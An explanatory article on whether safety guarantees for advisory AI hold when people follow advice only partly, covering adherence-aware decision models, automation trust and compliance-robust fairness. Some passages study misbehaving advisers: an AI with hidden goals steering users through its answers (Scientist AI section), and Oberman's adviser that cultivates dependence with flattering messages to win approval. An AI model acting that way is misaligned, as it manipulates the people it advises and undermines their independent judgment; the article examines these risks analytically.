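# Do Safety Guarantees for Advisory AI Hold When People Do Not Follow the Advice?

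## Advice, authority and two kinds of guarantee

An advisory system recommends an action but leaves a person to decide and act. For example, when another aircraft comes too close, an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment issues a resolution advisory, a cockpit instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The pilot then follows the instruction or does something else. Hospitals use software that suggests treatments, courts use scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and retailers use programs that suggest prices. Developers often prove or measure how safe the recommendations are, but whether anyone ends up safer also depends on what people do with the advice.

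A common way to sort automated systems is the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. In the version on SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety library, the computer at level 4 recommends one way to do a task. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation only if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto before it goes ahead, and at level 10, it acts without regard to the person.

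Strictly advisory systems sit at level 4 or below. A level 5 system asks for permission to act, as AI agents do when they show an approval prompt before, for example, deleting a file or sending an email. A person has the last word in both arrangements, but the effect of carelessness differs. If a pilot ignores a resolution advisory, the manoeuvre doesn't happen, but if a user clicks "yes" without reading the prompt, the agent carries out the action, whether it is good or bad.

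Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale puts human control and computer control at opposite ends of a single line, which implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He argues that a good design can have plenty of both. He also quotes Sheridan himself as surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. The scale is still useful for recording who performs the last step, but not for much else.

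### Guarantees about advice and guarantees about outcomes

An output guarantee is a proved or measured property of the recommendations themselves, such as "at most 1% of recommendations are unsafe". A joint guarantee is a property of what happens after a person has followed, changed or ignored the recommendations, such as "at most 1% of patients receive a dangerous dose". A developer can establish an output guarantee with a proof or a test set alone, but a joint guarantee also requires facts about how people respond to the recommendations.

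Adherence is how often a person does what the system recommends. It is selective when the person follows the system in some kinds of case but not others. An override is a decision to do something other than what the system recommended. Baseline behaviour is what the person would do without a recommendation. It matters because people who override usually fall back on something close to it.

Designers often skip this second step. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) note that most algorithms compute their recommendations on the assumption that people will follow them perfectly. They cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time and profitability fell by 5.77%. But the merchants' changes raised profitability for products with growing sales, where the tool had little history to go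 on. The override rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether people are making things better or worse.

### Carrying out good advice, catching bad advice

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It can depend on the person receiving the advice in two different ways.

One kind of guarantee depends on the person carrying out good advice. Designers of collision-avoidance equipment work to make the resolution advisory correct, and the pilot's job is to fly it promptly. Under-reliance, which means rejecting correct recommendations, defeats this kind of guarantee. The other kind depends on the person catching bad advice. For example, a developer concedes that a diagnostic program makes mistakes but points out that a doctor reviews every result. The danger here is over-reliance, which means following wrong recommendations. Researchers also call it automation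 bias when it comes from deferring to a machine.

Many safety cases implicitly rely on the person to follow the system when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. This is demanding because the person must tell the two situations apart in the time available, often with less information than the computer has. Measures that only make people more compliant, such as firmer wording or a rule that they must justify each override, will probably increase adherence to bad advice as well as good.

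The vocabulary for these failures comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most of the alarms people hear are false. They used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this affects the operator's performance. The operator is then left with whatever has not been automated, and both misuse and disuse become more likely.

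Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, tied these failures to trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can trust the automation but not rely on it, for example when there is no time to engage it. Trust that exceeds what the system can do (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust) can lead to disuse. Lee and See give real cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

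Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand, avoids both errors. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a user, knowing this, follows a random 99% of its recommendations. The user's trust matches the system's average performance, but the user still follows 99% of the bad advice. A person whose job is to catch bad advice needs what Lee and See call "resolution" and "temporal specificity", both of which this user's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity is how closely trust tracks changes in capability from moment to moment.

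### The argument for AI that only advises

Some researchers argue that keeping AI in an advisory role is itself a safety measure. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues have made the most developed version of this argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that "understanding is intrinsically safer than acting" and proposes a "Scientist AI" that only explains observations and answers questions with probabilities.

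According to the proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to affect the world, and removing any one of these should prevent most scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its only "actions" are probability estimates, and its training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers, so it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the idea, contrasts this design with systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes, which can become goal-directed in ways nobody specified.

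The 2025 proposal concedes that answers still affect the world "because they inform the decisions of its users, who do act in the world". An adviser with hidden goals could pursue them by choosing its answers, and even an honest forecast can bring about the event it predicts. The proposed remedies concern the adviser. Users can ask for predictions about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no effect, and a second copy of the system can check whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

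The person's role in this scheme depends on how the AI is used. In scientific research, the first use the proposal lists, the AI suggests informative experiments and humans carry out that advice by performing them. The proposal also describes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It estimates the chance that another AI's intended action will cause harm, and the action does not go ahead if the chance is too high. In ambiguous or high-risk cases, the guardrail can defer to humans. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with safety criteria that let an action proceed, send it for further verification or human approval, or withhold it. When the AI is used as a guardrail, the person has to decide the cases it could not settle, which are probably the hardest ones.

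A simpler argument for advice-only AI is that the person acts as a filter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) states the premise: an unreliable or misaligned system can do harm only to the extent that it persuades people to accept its conclusions or act on its advice. This seems right for a purely advisory system, but the protection depends on how well people filter, and the paper's experiments give a mixed picture. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time. This was a severe test, because the questions were hard enough that people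 in a pilot study did no better than chance. But people tend to ask for advice on questions they cannot answer themselves.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since tried to turn the Scientist AI idea into a formal safety argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they prove that, under stated conditions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors with similar training error, and C_bad is the most by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues only informally that both factors are small. It does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by humans, or agents built on top of the predictor.

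This is close to a pure output guarantee, although its definition of "dangerous" refers to harm in the world. The probability of that harm is the one an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, so users' reactions are forecast rather than observed. The paper also measures harm relative to what would happen if the system gave no answer. A good answer that everybody ignores therefore counts as harmless, because it leaves people as they would have been without it. That standard is reasonable for an argument about rogue AI but wrong for a collision-avoidance system, which is meant to prevent an accident that would otherwise happen.

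### One decision in numbers

A small calculation shows how far the two kinds of guarantee can diverge. Consider a single decision, and let

- e be the chance that the advice is unsafe,
- f_w be the chance that the person follows it when it is wrong,
- f_r be the chance that the person follows it when it is right,
- u be the chance that the person's own choice is unsafe.

An unsafe outcome can arise in three ways. The advice is wrong and the person follows it, with probability e·f_w. Or the advice is wrong, the person rejects it and then makes an unsafe choice anyway, with probability e(1−f_w)u. Or the advice is right, and the person rejects it and makes an unsafe choice, with probability (1−e)(1−f_r)u. The total is

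e·f_w + e(1−f_w)u + (1−e)(1−f_r)u.

Suppose that advice is unsafe 1% of the time, that a person follows 90% of it whether or not it is safe, and that the person's own choices are unsafe 20% of the time. Following unsafe advice then leads to an unsafe choice in 0.90% of cases, rejecting unsafe advice in 0.02%, and rejecting safe advice in 1.98%, for a total of 2.9%. This is far below the 20% for the person acting alone, but nearly three times the 1% in the output guarantee. About two thirds of the total comes from rejecting safe advice.

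| Situation (u = 0.2 throughout) | e | f_w | f_r | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9% |
| Advice ten times safer | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| Person follows wrong advice half as often | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| Person follows right advice more often | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| Advice ten times safer, but more refusals | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 3.1% |

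Making the advice ten times safer helps less than one might expect. Even flawless advice would leave 2% of outcomes unsafe, because the person still rejects one recommendation in ten. Raising f_r to 0.99 reduces unsafe outcomes much more. The last row is perhaps the most worrying for a developer. If the tenfold improvement makes the system more annoying to use, for instance through extra false alarms, a drop of five percentage points in adherence to right advice would cancel the gain.

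These results depend on the advice being much safer than the person's own choices. If instead the advice is unsafe 20% of the time (e) and the person's own choices only 2% (u), then 18.2% of outcomes are unsafe with f_w and f_r both at 0.9. Raising f_r to 0.99 barely changes this (18.1%), while halving f_w reduces it to 9.4%. In general, changing f_r by one percentage point has a larger effect than changing f_w by the same amount whenever u is larger than e. The ratio of the two effects is the odds of an unsafe choice by the person divided by the odds of unsafe advice, which is about 25 in the first example. So whether a safety case should concentrate on raising f_r or lowering f_w depends on baseline behaviour, which an evaluation of the advice alone does not measure.

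When f_w and f_r both equal f, the formula reduces to f·e + (1−f)·u, a weighted average of the system's error rate and the person's. In this model, the combined error rate can be lower than both only if the person follows right advice more readily than wrong advice, and higher than both only if the person does the reverse.

The model uses the same u for every case, a simplification that could matter a lot. A doctor who overrides the software because she knows something it does not will have a lower u in those cases, and the formula will overstate the harm from refusal. If instead the advice tends to fail in cases that are hard for everyone, u will be higher where the advice is wrong, and the person will be a weaker safeguard than the average suggests. The calculation also covers only one decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that over a series of decisions, even rare departures from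 the advice can produce results arbitrarily worse than either the system or the person would achieve alone.

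## Mathematics of advice that is only partly followed

In most real uses of advice, today's choice changes tomorrow's situation, which a formula for one decision leaves out. For example, raising a patient's dose on Monday can change the patient's condition on Tuesday. The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of a set of states, and the person picks an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its return is the total reward it earns on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by λ^t, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more later rewards count.

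Grand-Clément and Pauphilet add an adviser to this model. An algorithm recommends a policy π_alg, the person's baseline behaviour is a policy π_base, and the adherence level θ determines how the two combine into the effective policy, which is what the person actually does:

π_eff = θ·π_alg + (1−θ)·π_base.

In the simplest model, the person follows the advice at each step with probability θ and otherwise reverts to the baseline policy. Adherence is not selective, because θ is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. For a single decision, the result is the weighted average described earlier. Over a series of decisions, the result can be better than always following the advice or always following the baseline, or it can be worse than both.

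### A five-state example

The person starts in State 1, which gives no reward, and moves either to State 2, which gives a reward of 0.1, or to State 3, which gives none. The person then moves to State 4 or State 5 and stays there permanently. State 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the first version of the example, State 5 gives a reward of 0.

The baseline policy goes from State 1 to State 3 to State 4. It also includes a mistake, going from State 2 to State 5, but a person on the baseline route never visits State 2. In medicine, State 2 might be a new treatment that the doctor is not used to prescribing. The advice is to go from State 1 to State 2 to State 4, which earns the extra 0.1. The advice also wrongly directs anyone in State 3 to State 5, though nobody reaches State 3 if they follow the advice perfectly.

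With a discount factor of 0.5, reaching State 4 is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.50, and the 0.1 in State 2 is worth 0.05. The baseline therefore returns 0.50, and always following the advice returns 0.55. But a person who decides at each step whether to follow the advice can take four routes.

| At State 1 | At the next state | Route | Chance | Chance at θ = 0.9 | Return if State 5 pays 0 | Return if State 5 pays 2 |
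|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | 1→2→4 | θ² | 81% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Follows | Refuses | 1→2→5 | θ(1−θ) | 9% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Refuses | Follows | 1→3→5 | (1−θ)θ | 9% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 1→3→4 | (1−θ)² | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When State 5 gives a reward of 0, the average reward over the four routes is 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95), where θ is the adherence rate. This is 0.455 at 90% adherence and 0.275 at 50%. The advice is better than no advice only if adherence is above 95%.

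Each policy is acceptable alone because it avoids the state where it would go wrong. A person who switches from one policy to the other midway ends up in State 5, which neither policy reaches alone. Someone who chose once, at the start, whether to follow all of the advice or none of it would avoid State 5. With a 90% chance of choosing the advice, their expected return would be 0.545, the weighted average of the two policies' returns.

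Part of the loss comes from the careless instruction in State 3, which the designer could fix. If the advice there were to go to State 4, the return would be 0.50 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9). This would remove the loss at 90% adherence, but at 50% the return would still be only 0.40. The remaining loss comes from leading people into State 2, which is good only if they also follow the next piece of advice.

In the second version of the example, State 5 gives a reward of 2, and the same switching helps. The return is 0.635 at 90% adherence and 0.775 at 50%, and the mixture beats both policies at any adherence between 5% and 100%. This is mostly luck, because both policies wrongly avoid State 5 and a person who mixes them sometimes reaches it by accident. An algorithm with the correct value for State 5 would recommend going from State 1 to 2 to 5, for a return of 1.05. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point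 out that the mixture cannot beat both policies if either is optimal. The model also doesn't describe people who override the algorithm because they have information it lacks, as the car-parts merchants seem to have done with growing products.

### How large the loss can be

Proposition 4.1 of the paper generalises the first version. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1 and any amount M, however large, there is a decision problem in which advice computed for perfect adherence returns at least M less than the baseline.

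The proof reuses the five states. For a general discount factor, the baseline return is B = λ²/(1−λ), and the effective return differs from it by

2θB(θ − θ̃), where θ̃ = 1 − 0.1(1−λ)/(2λ).

Here θ̃ is the break-even adherence, which was 0.95 when λ was 0.5. As λ approaches 1, θ̃ also approaches 1, so any fixed θ below 1 eventually falls below θ̃. B grows without limit, and the difference goes to minus infinity. For example, with λ = 0.99 and 99% adherence, advice that would have added 0.10 if the person had always followed it subtracts 1.84 instead.

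In this example, the loss can be arbitrarily large in absolute terms, but as a share of the baseline return it never exceeds 2θ(1−θ), which is at most a half. In the last case, the baseline return is 98, so the loss is about 2%. Plans with more dependent steps could do worse, since a person with 95% adherence has only a 36% chance of following 20 recommendations in a row. The result matters for a safety case because no adherence level below 100% is enough to rule out harm from good advice without knowing more about the problem.

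Simulations in the same paper suggest more moderate losses. They cover two problems, deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine and a stylised choice of drug dose for a patient whose health can worsen. For each problem, they compare the ordinary advice, computed for θ = 1, with the best advice for the person's actual adherence.

| Problem | Baseline behaviour | Ordinary advice is still best at adherence above | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
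|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repair | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Drug dose | Always low | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Drug dose | Always medium | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Drug dose | Always high | 0.20 | About 0% |

The baseline seems to matter at least as much as the adherence level. The largest loss in the first problem falls to 4.01% with a baseline that does repair a broken machine. These are toy models with ten states or fewer, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real hospital or factory.

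When decisions don't affect each other, the best decision is also the best recommendation, even if people follow the advice only some of the time. This holds, for example, when patients arrive independently and treating one doesn't affect the next. Refusals reduce the benefit of the advice, but it is still worth giving.

### Fitting the advice to the expected adherence

As a remedy, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing π_alg so that π_eff, the policy the person will actually carry out, has the highest return. This takes little extra computation. For each state and possible recommendation, the designer averages the rewards and transition probabilities over two cases: the person complies, with probability θ, or falls back on the baseline. These averages define a new Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. The best advice is a fixed rule that needs no randomness or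 memory of earlier steps.

In the first version of the example, this method recommends the baseline route when θ is below 0.9 and the route through State 2 when θ is above 0.9. At 50% adherence, it earns 0.50, compared with 0.275 for the original advice.

In the model, such advice cannot do worse than the baseline, because the designer can always recommend what the person already does. Mixing the baseline with itself gives the baseline at every θ, so the best recommendation must be at least as good.

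A similar argument shows that the return from the best advice never falls as adherence rises. When a client is more compliant, the adviser can reproduce the effect of lower adherence by sometimes recommending the baseline. But the designer has to recompute the advice as adherence changes. If the advice stayed the same, raising adherence from 10% to 40% would cut the return in the example from 0.415 to 0.28.

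This "no worse than baseline" result is a joint guarantee, but it covers only the average return. If the reward combines safety with cost or convenience, advice could improve the return and still cause more accidents. The method can also conflict with output guarantees. Advice fitted to 50% adherence may recommend a second-best action by design, so a test that compares each recommendation with the ideal decision would give it a lower score even when the joint result is better.

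A person's reasons for departing from the advice have little effect on what to recommend. If adherence is random, with an average of θ and independent across steps, the expected return is exactly that of the mixture. If an adversary instead picks the adherence in each state and at each step, anywhere between θ and 1, to do the most damage, the best advice is still the same. In every state, that advice is at least as good as the baseline action, given what will follow, because otherwise the designer would have recommended the baseline action. The adversary therefore does the most damage by setting adherence to its minimum, θ, everywhere.

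This equivalence holds only for the optimised advice. Under the original advice in the example, a person who follows a random half of the recommendations gets 0.275. An adversary who must follow at least half can reduce this to 0.15 by always obeying the bad instruction in State 3. If a person will accept changes to their usual practice in only a limited number of states, it is computationally hard even to approximate the worst case closely.

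### Learning adherence from data

A designer rarely knows θ in advance. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates it while the system runs. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The paper's version also tracks the share of recommendations the person follows and uses it to weight two forecasts, one in which the person takes the best recommendation at the next step and one in which they fall back on the baseline. The paper proves that the learned values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1.

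Faros and colleagues tested the method on simulated stock ordering and machine repair, with adherence set to 0.7. It earned more on average than ordinary Q-learning or the baseline alone. At adherence below 0.5, it was only slightly better than the baseline. The simulations used a fixed learning rate of 0.9, whereas the convergence theorem requires rates that shrink over time, so the results do not directly illustrate the theorem.

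Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, allow adherence to vary with both the state and the recommendation. They also give the machine the option to "defer", which means saying nothing and leaving the person to their usual behaviour. Their first algorithm, UCB-AD, knows the environment and the person's baseline policy but not their adherence. It works in a loop:

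1. Start by assuming that the person will follow every recommendation.
2. Compute the best advice under the current estimate of adherence.
3. Give that advice for one episode and record what the person does.
4. Lower the estimate as far as the data justify, leaving a margin for uncertainty, and repeat.

The optimism makes the algorithm explore. The best achievable return rises with adherence, so overestimating adherence leads to overestimating the return, and trying the advice corrects the error. The number of episodes in which the advice falls more than ε short of the best is of order H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a general-purpose algorithm of the same type, this number has an extra factor of H.

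UCB-AD starts by giving the advice designed for perfect adherence, which is a safety concern because Proposition 4.1 shows that this advice can be worse than none. The theorem limits how many episodes go badly but not how much harm each one does. The limit is also loose. For a game with 20 steps, 140 states and 3 actions, the formula with ε = 1 gives about 24 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Algorithms usually learn much faster than such worst-case bounds suggest, but a hospital could not rely on that.

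A second algorithm starts without knowing the environment, the baseline or the adherence. It explores first and then computes advice for any chosen penalty β on giving advice. The resulting policy gives advice only where doing so, and advising optimally from then on, is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone until the end. The algorithm's bound grows with the fifth power of H.

The main test was a version of Flappy Bird, in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. Chen and colleagues simulated one player who chases stars and another who avoids walls. Both followed advice with probability 0.9, except advice to make the aggressive move "Up-Up", which they followed with probability 0.7. UCB-AD lost less reward while learning than a leading general-purpose algorithm. With β = 0.3, the second algorithm mostly gave no advice to the star-chaser where there were few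 walls, or to the wall-avoider where there were few stars. This is sensible, but no human took part, and the simulated players had exactly the fixed habits that the theory assumes.

### When adherence is unknown or moves

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the designer knows only that θ lies in some range, the best cautious choice is the advice for the lowest value in that range. The designer therefore needs only a valid lower bound to make this choice. In the five-state example, underestimating adherence lowers the return by at most 0.05, the gain given up by taking the baseline route. Overestimating adherence can lower the return more, since advice designed for 95% adherence returns 0.40 if the true figure is 50%.

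A valid lower bound on adherence is hard to find because, when the advice matches what the person would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether they followed it. If the two coincide in 80% of cases and the person follows half of the advice in the rest, the logs will show 90% agreement, although true adherence is 50%. A cautious system that falls back to recommending what people would do anyway also stops collecting evidence about adherence, so it would not detect if people became more willing to follow its advice.

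The assumption that θ is stable is weaker still. Several recent models let adherence respond to the advice itself, and they disagree about the direction:

- In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), completing a treatment task uses up a patient's capacity for engagement. Following one recommendation makes the patient temporarily less likely to follow the next, and more demanding treatments have a different cost from lighter ones.
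- In the simulation in *When not to help* (2025), frequent and redundant advice reduces engagement, so people follow less of it when they need it most. Simulated users made 91% correct decisions when the AI timed its advice well, 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did.
- In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), trust can go up or down, depending on whether the system issued a recommendation and whether the worker's health loss then crossed a threshold.
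- Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has reliance grow with use and fade with disuse, at a rate that the adviser's messages control.

The last of these is the most troubling for a safety case. Oberman uses almost the same mixture as the adherence model, but makes the share of behaviour that follows the advice a quantity the adviser can influence. If ε_t is that share at step t, then

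ε_{t+1} = (1−δ)ε_t + η(1−ε_t),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message cultivates it. Flattering or dependence-building messages have a high η. An adviser rewarded for approval in each round may find it worthwhile to spend early rounds building reliance. In one worked example, the optimal adviser never does this in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. An evaluator who measured influence once, at deployment, or who tested only short sessions would miss the change.

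Oberman also reaches the opposite conclusion to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet about whether more adherence is good. In his model, if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, more influence never improves, and can worsen, the outcome that the person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. The two results are compatible because Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume an adviser that maximises the person's own return, while Oberman considers the worst adviser possible. Whether to encourage adherence therefore depends on how confident one is in the adviser's goals. Oberman calls his equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and the session lengths have no empirical meaning.

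It would be a mistake to build a guarantee on any one of these models. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn that any rule for how adherence changes may rest on the wrong explanation of why people depart from advice. They suggest instead continuing to estimate θ from recent behaviour, which helps if θ changes slowly or in occasional jumps, but probably not if the adviser is changing θ on purpose.

### When the baseline is uncertain or people react to the content

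The guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline depends on the designer knowing the baseline. If the designer has estimated it wrongly, advice meant to match what the person already does may push them towards something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to compute advice for the worst baseline in a set of plausible ones, if the uncertainty in each state is separate from that in the others. Letting the system defer is a simpler safeguard, because a person who gets no advice follows their baseline whether or not the designer knows what it is.

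Even withholding advice works only if the baseline does not change. People who have relied on advice for years may get worse at deciding without it, and none of the algorithms above accounts for this. Oberman lists this as a limitation of his own model.

The formula also assumes that people who refuse advice fall back on the same baseline action whatever the advice was. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, so what people do when they refuse can depend on what the assistant recommended. The algorithm is not given these response patterns. It estimates each recommendation's average loss from records of past responses, which have noise added to protect privacy. The paper simulates a driver travelling at 23 metres per second, 35 metres behind another car, whom an assistant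 advises to speed up, slow down or hold speed.

Gentle acceleration, at 0.5 m/s², has the lowest loss if the driver complies. But in the scenario with 45% compliance, most simulated drivers who reject this advice brake at 1 m/s², the worst available action. Those who reject advice to hold speed mostly accelerate, which has a much lower loss. From the response rates that Ma and colleagues give, the expected loss is about 1.02 for recommending gentle acceleration and 0.92 for recommending a steady speed. The best action is therefore not the best one to recommend, although it would be in a single decision like this if drivers who rejected the advice followed a fixed baseline.

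If the designer knows that at most 10% of drivers will depart from any recommendation, the designer can prove from the losses alone that gentle acceleration is the best advice, whatever those drivers do instead. If up to 20% may depart, any of three of the five options could be the best advice, and if up to 55% may, any of the five could be. When refusals are rare, knowing an upper limit on them can therefore replace a model of drivers' behaviour. However, the drivers' responses were synthetic, and the method assumes that these responses do not change while the system collects its records.

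Evidence from real people suggests that whether they follow advice depends on its content. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants set prices in competition with each other, and an algorithm recommended a price of either 1 or 4. The sellers would have colluded if they had always followed the recommendations, and their prices should have matched those of a comparison group without advice if they had ignored them. Instead, prices were consistently lower than in that group. Participants tended to override recommendations that involved punishing a rival, especially when following them looked costly, and this prolonged the price wars. Partly following the advice was worse for the sellers than always following it or ignoring it, much as in the five-state example, but it was better for their customers.

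Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can account for some of this by giving each state and action its own adherence level, so that a small change in dose is more likely to be accepted than a large one. The problem can still be solved efficiently, but the designer must estimate many more numbers. If adherence also depends on whom the decision is about, advice that treats groups alike can still lead to unequal outcomes.

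An adviser who expects the client to follow advice only partly may also have an incentive to exaggerate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) derives the best recommendation for an adviser whose client blends the advice with a prior opinion and sometimes with the output of a personal AI. Without the personal AI, the formula is r + (r − μ₀)/r_A, where r is the decision the adviser wants, μ₀ is the client's prior opinion and r_A is the weight of the advice relative to that opinion. Suppose a doctor leans towards 10 mg, the right dose is 20 mg, and the doctor gives the advice and the prior opinion equal weight. The adviser should then recommend 30 mg, which leads this doctor to settle on 20 mg but would lead a colleague who trusts the system completely to give 30 mg.

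## Designs whose guarantees survive refusal

Advice fitted to a person's expected adherence is reliable only while the estimate of adherence is accurate. Some designers therefore look for guarantees that don't need such an estimate. One way is to limit what the system recommends, so that no pattern of refusals can make matters worse. Another is to remove the option of refusing, by accepting only choices from a list. Designers can also calculate which pieces of advice the person must follow for the guarantee to hold, and give the machine more control where the person can't be relied on to follow them.

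### Advice that is safe under any pattern of adherence

The first approach is best developed for fairness between groups, where selective adherence can turn equal advice into unequal decisions.

Advice that ignores people's group can still lead to unequal treatment. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked participants to estimate people's maths test scores from their age, gender and education. Participants saw the average score of similar people as a guide. In preliminary results, when the averages pooled men and women, participants estimated lower scores for women than for men, although the women had done better. The difference nearly disappeared when men and women had separate averages. Leaving out gender, a common way to make algorithms fairer, here left a mistaken belief uncorrected.

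Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for advice that cannot reduce fairness, however selectively decision-makers follow it. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often deserving people get a favourable decision, such as a loan for an applicant who would repay it. For each type of case in each group, the decision-maker either adopts the advice or does what they would have done without it. Advice is "compliance-robustly fair" if no combination of these choices makes the gap larger than it would have been without the advice.

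Call the group that does worse under the person's own decisions the worse-off group. Theorem 1 of the paper states that advice is compliance-robustly fair if and only if:

- for every type of case, the advised rate for the worse-off group is no lower than the person's own rate
- for every type of case, the advised rate for the better-off group is no higher than the person's own rate
- the overall gap in the advice is no larger than the person's own gap.

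Suppose there is only one type of case, and a loan officer approves 80% of deserving applicants in the first group and 60% in the second. The table compares two sets of advice, each perfectly fair on its own.

| Officer follows the advice for | Approvals if advice is 90% for both | Gap | Approvals if advice is 70% for both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 80% and 60% | 20 points | 80% and 60% | 20 points |
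| First group only | 90% and 60% | 30 points | 70% and 60% | 10 points |
| Second group only | 80% and 90% | 10 points | 80% and 70% | 10 points |
| Both groups | 90% and 90% | 0 | 70% and 70% | 0 |

Recommending a 90% approval rate breaks the second condition because it is above the officer's own rate for the first group. Recommending 70% meets all three conditions, and the gap never exceeds 20 points. Recommending 80% for both groups would also be safe, so the conditions can be met without the officer turning down more people. But they forbid recommending more approvals for the better-off group, even if the officer is too strict with everyone.

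The theorem holds because, under the first two conditions, following the advice can only lower the better-off group's rate or raise the other group's. The third condition prevents an overshoot. Advice of 50% for the better-off group and 90% for the other would meet the first two conditions, but an officer who followed all of it would create a 40-point gap in the opposite direction.

The result also covers people who follow advice at random, average it with their own opinion, or accept it only when it is close to what they already think. The designer does not need to estimate adherence but does need to know the baseline. If each estimated baseline rate is off by up to ε, the gap can grow by up to 4ε. With errors of two percentage points, the officer's 20-point gap could grow to 28 points.

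The proof also assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the advice, an assumption that the simulated drivers of Ma and colleagues would violate. The model treats each case separately, so it doesn't cover the losses from switching midway in the five-state example.

Corollary 1 shows that if the person already treats the two groups equally, the only compliance-robustly fair advice is to do exactly what the person already does. Any other advice could create a disparity between the groups if the person followed it selectively. A judge who is even-handed but often wrong could therefore not be given useful advice under this standard.

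### Why fair advice and fair outcomes can conflict

If a person isn't perfectly fair, robust advice can usually improve accuracy too. Ge and colleagues prove that it can whenever the person is too harsh on some members of the worse-off group or too lenient towards some members of the better-off group. The best robust advice then moves the person's rates towards the most accurate ones where the conditions allow, and leaves the other rates unchanged.

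Also requiring the advice to be fair by itself can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the loan officer's rates of 80% and 60% are already the most accurate that the available information allows. Advice that repeats those rates is robust and accurate, but unfair by itself. Advice of 70% for both groups is fair and robust, but less accurate than the officer. Ge and colleagues prove that even when the person's decisions are not optimal, some problems have no advice that is fair by itself, compliance-robustly fair and at least as accurate as the person. The conflict disappears if the most accurate policy is fair, but they consider this unlikely in practice.

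They conclude that it may be better to give accurate, robust advice that is unfair by itself. An output guarantee then conflicts with a joint guarantee. An auditor who checked only the recommendations would reject the advice that protects the final decisions, and might approve advice that widens the gap.

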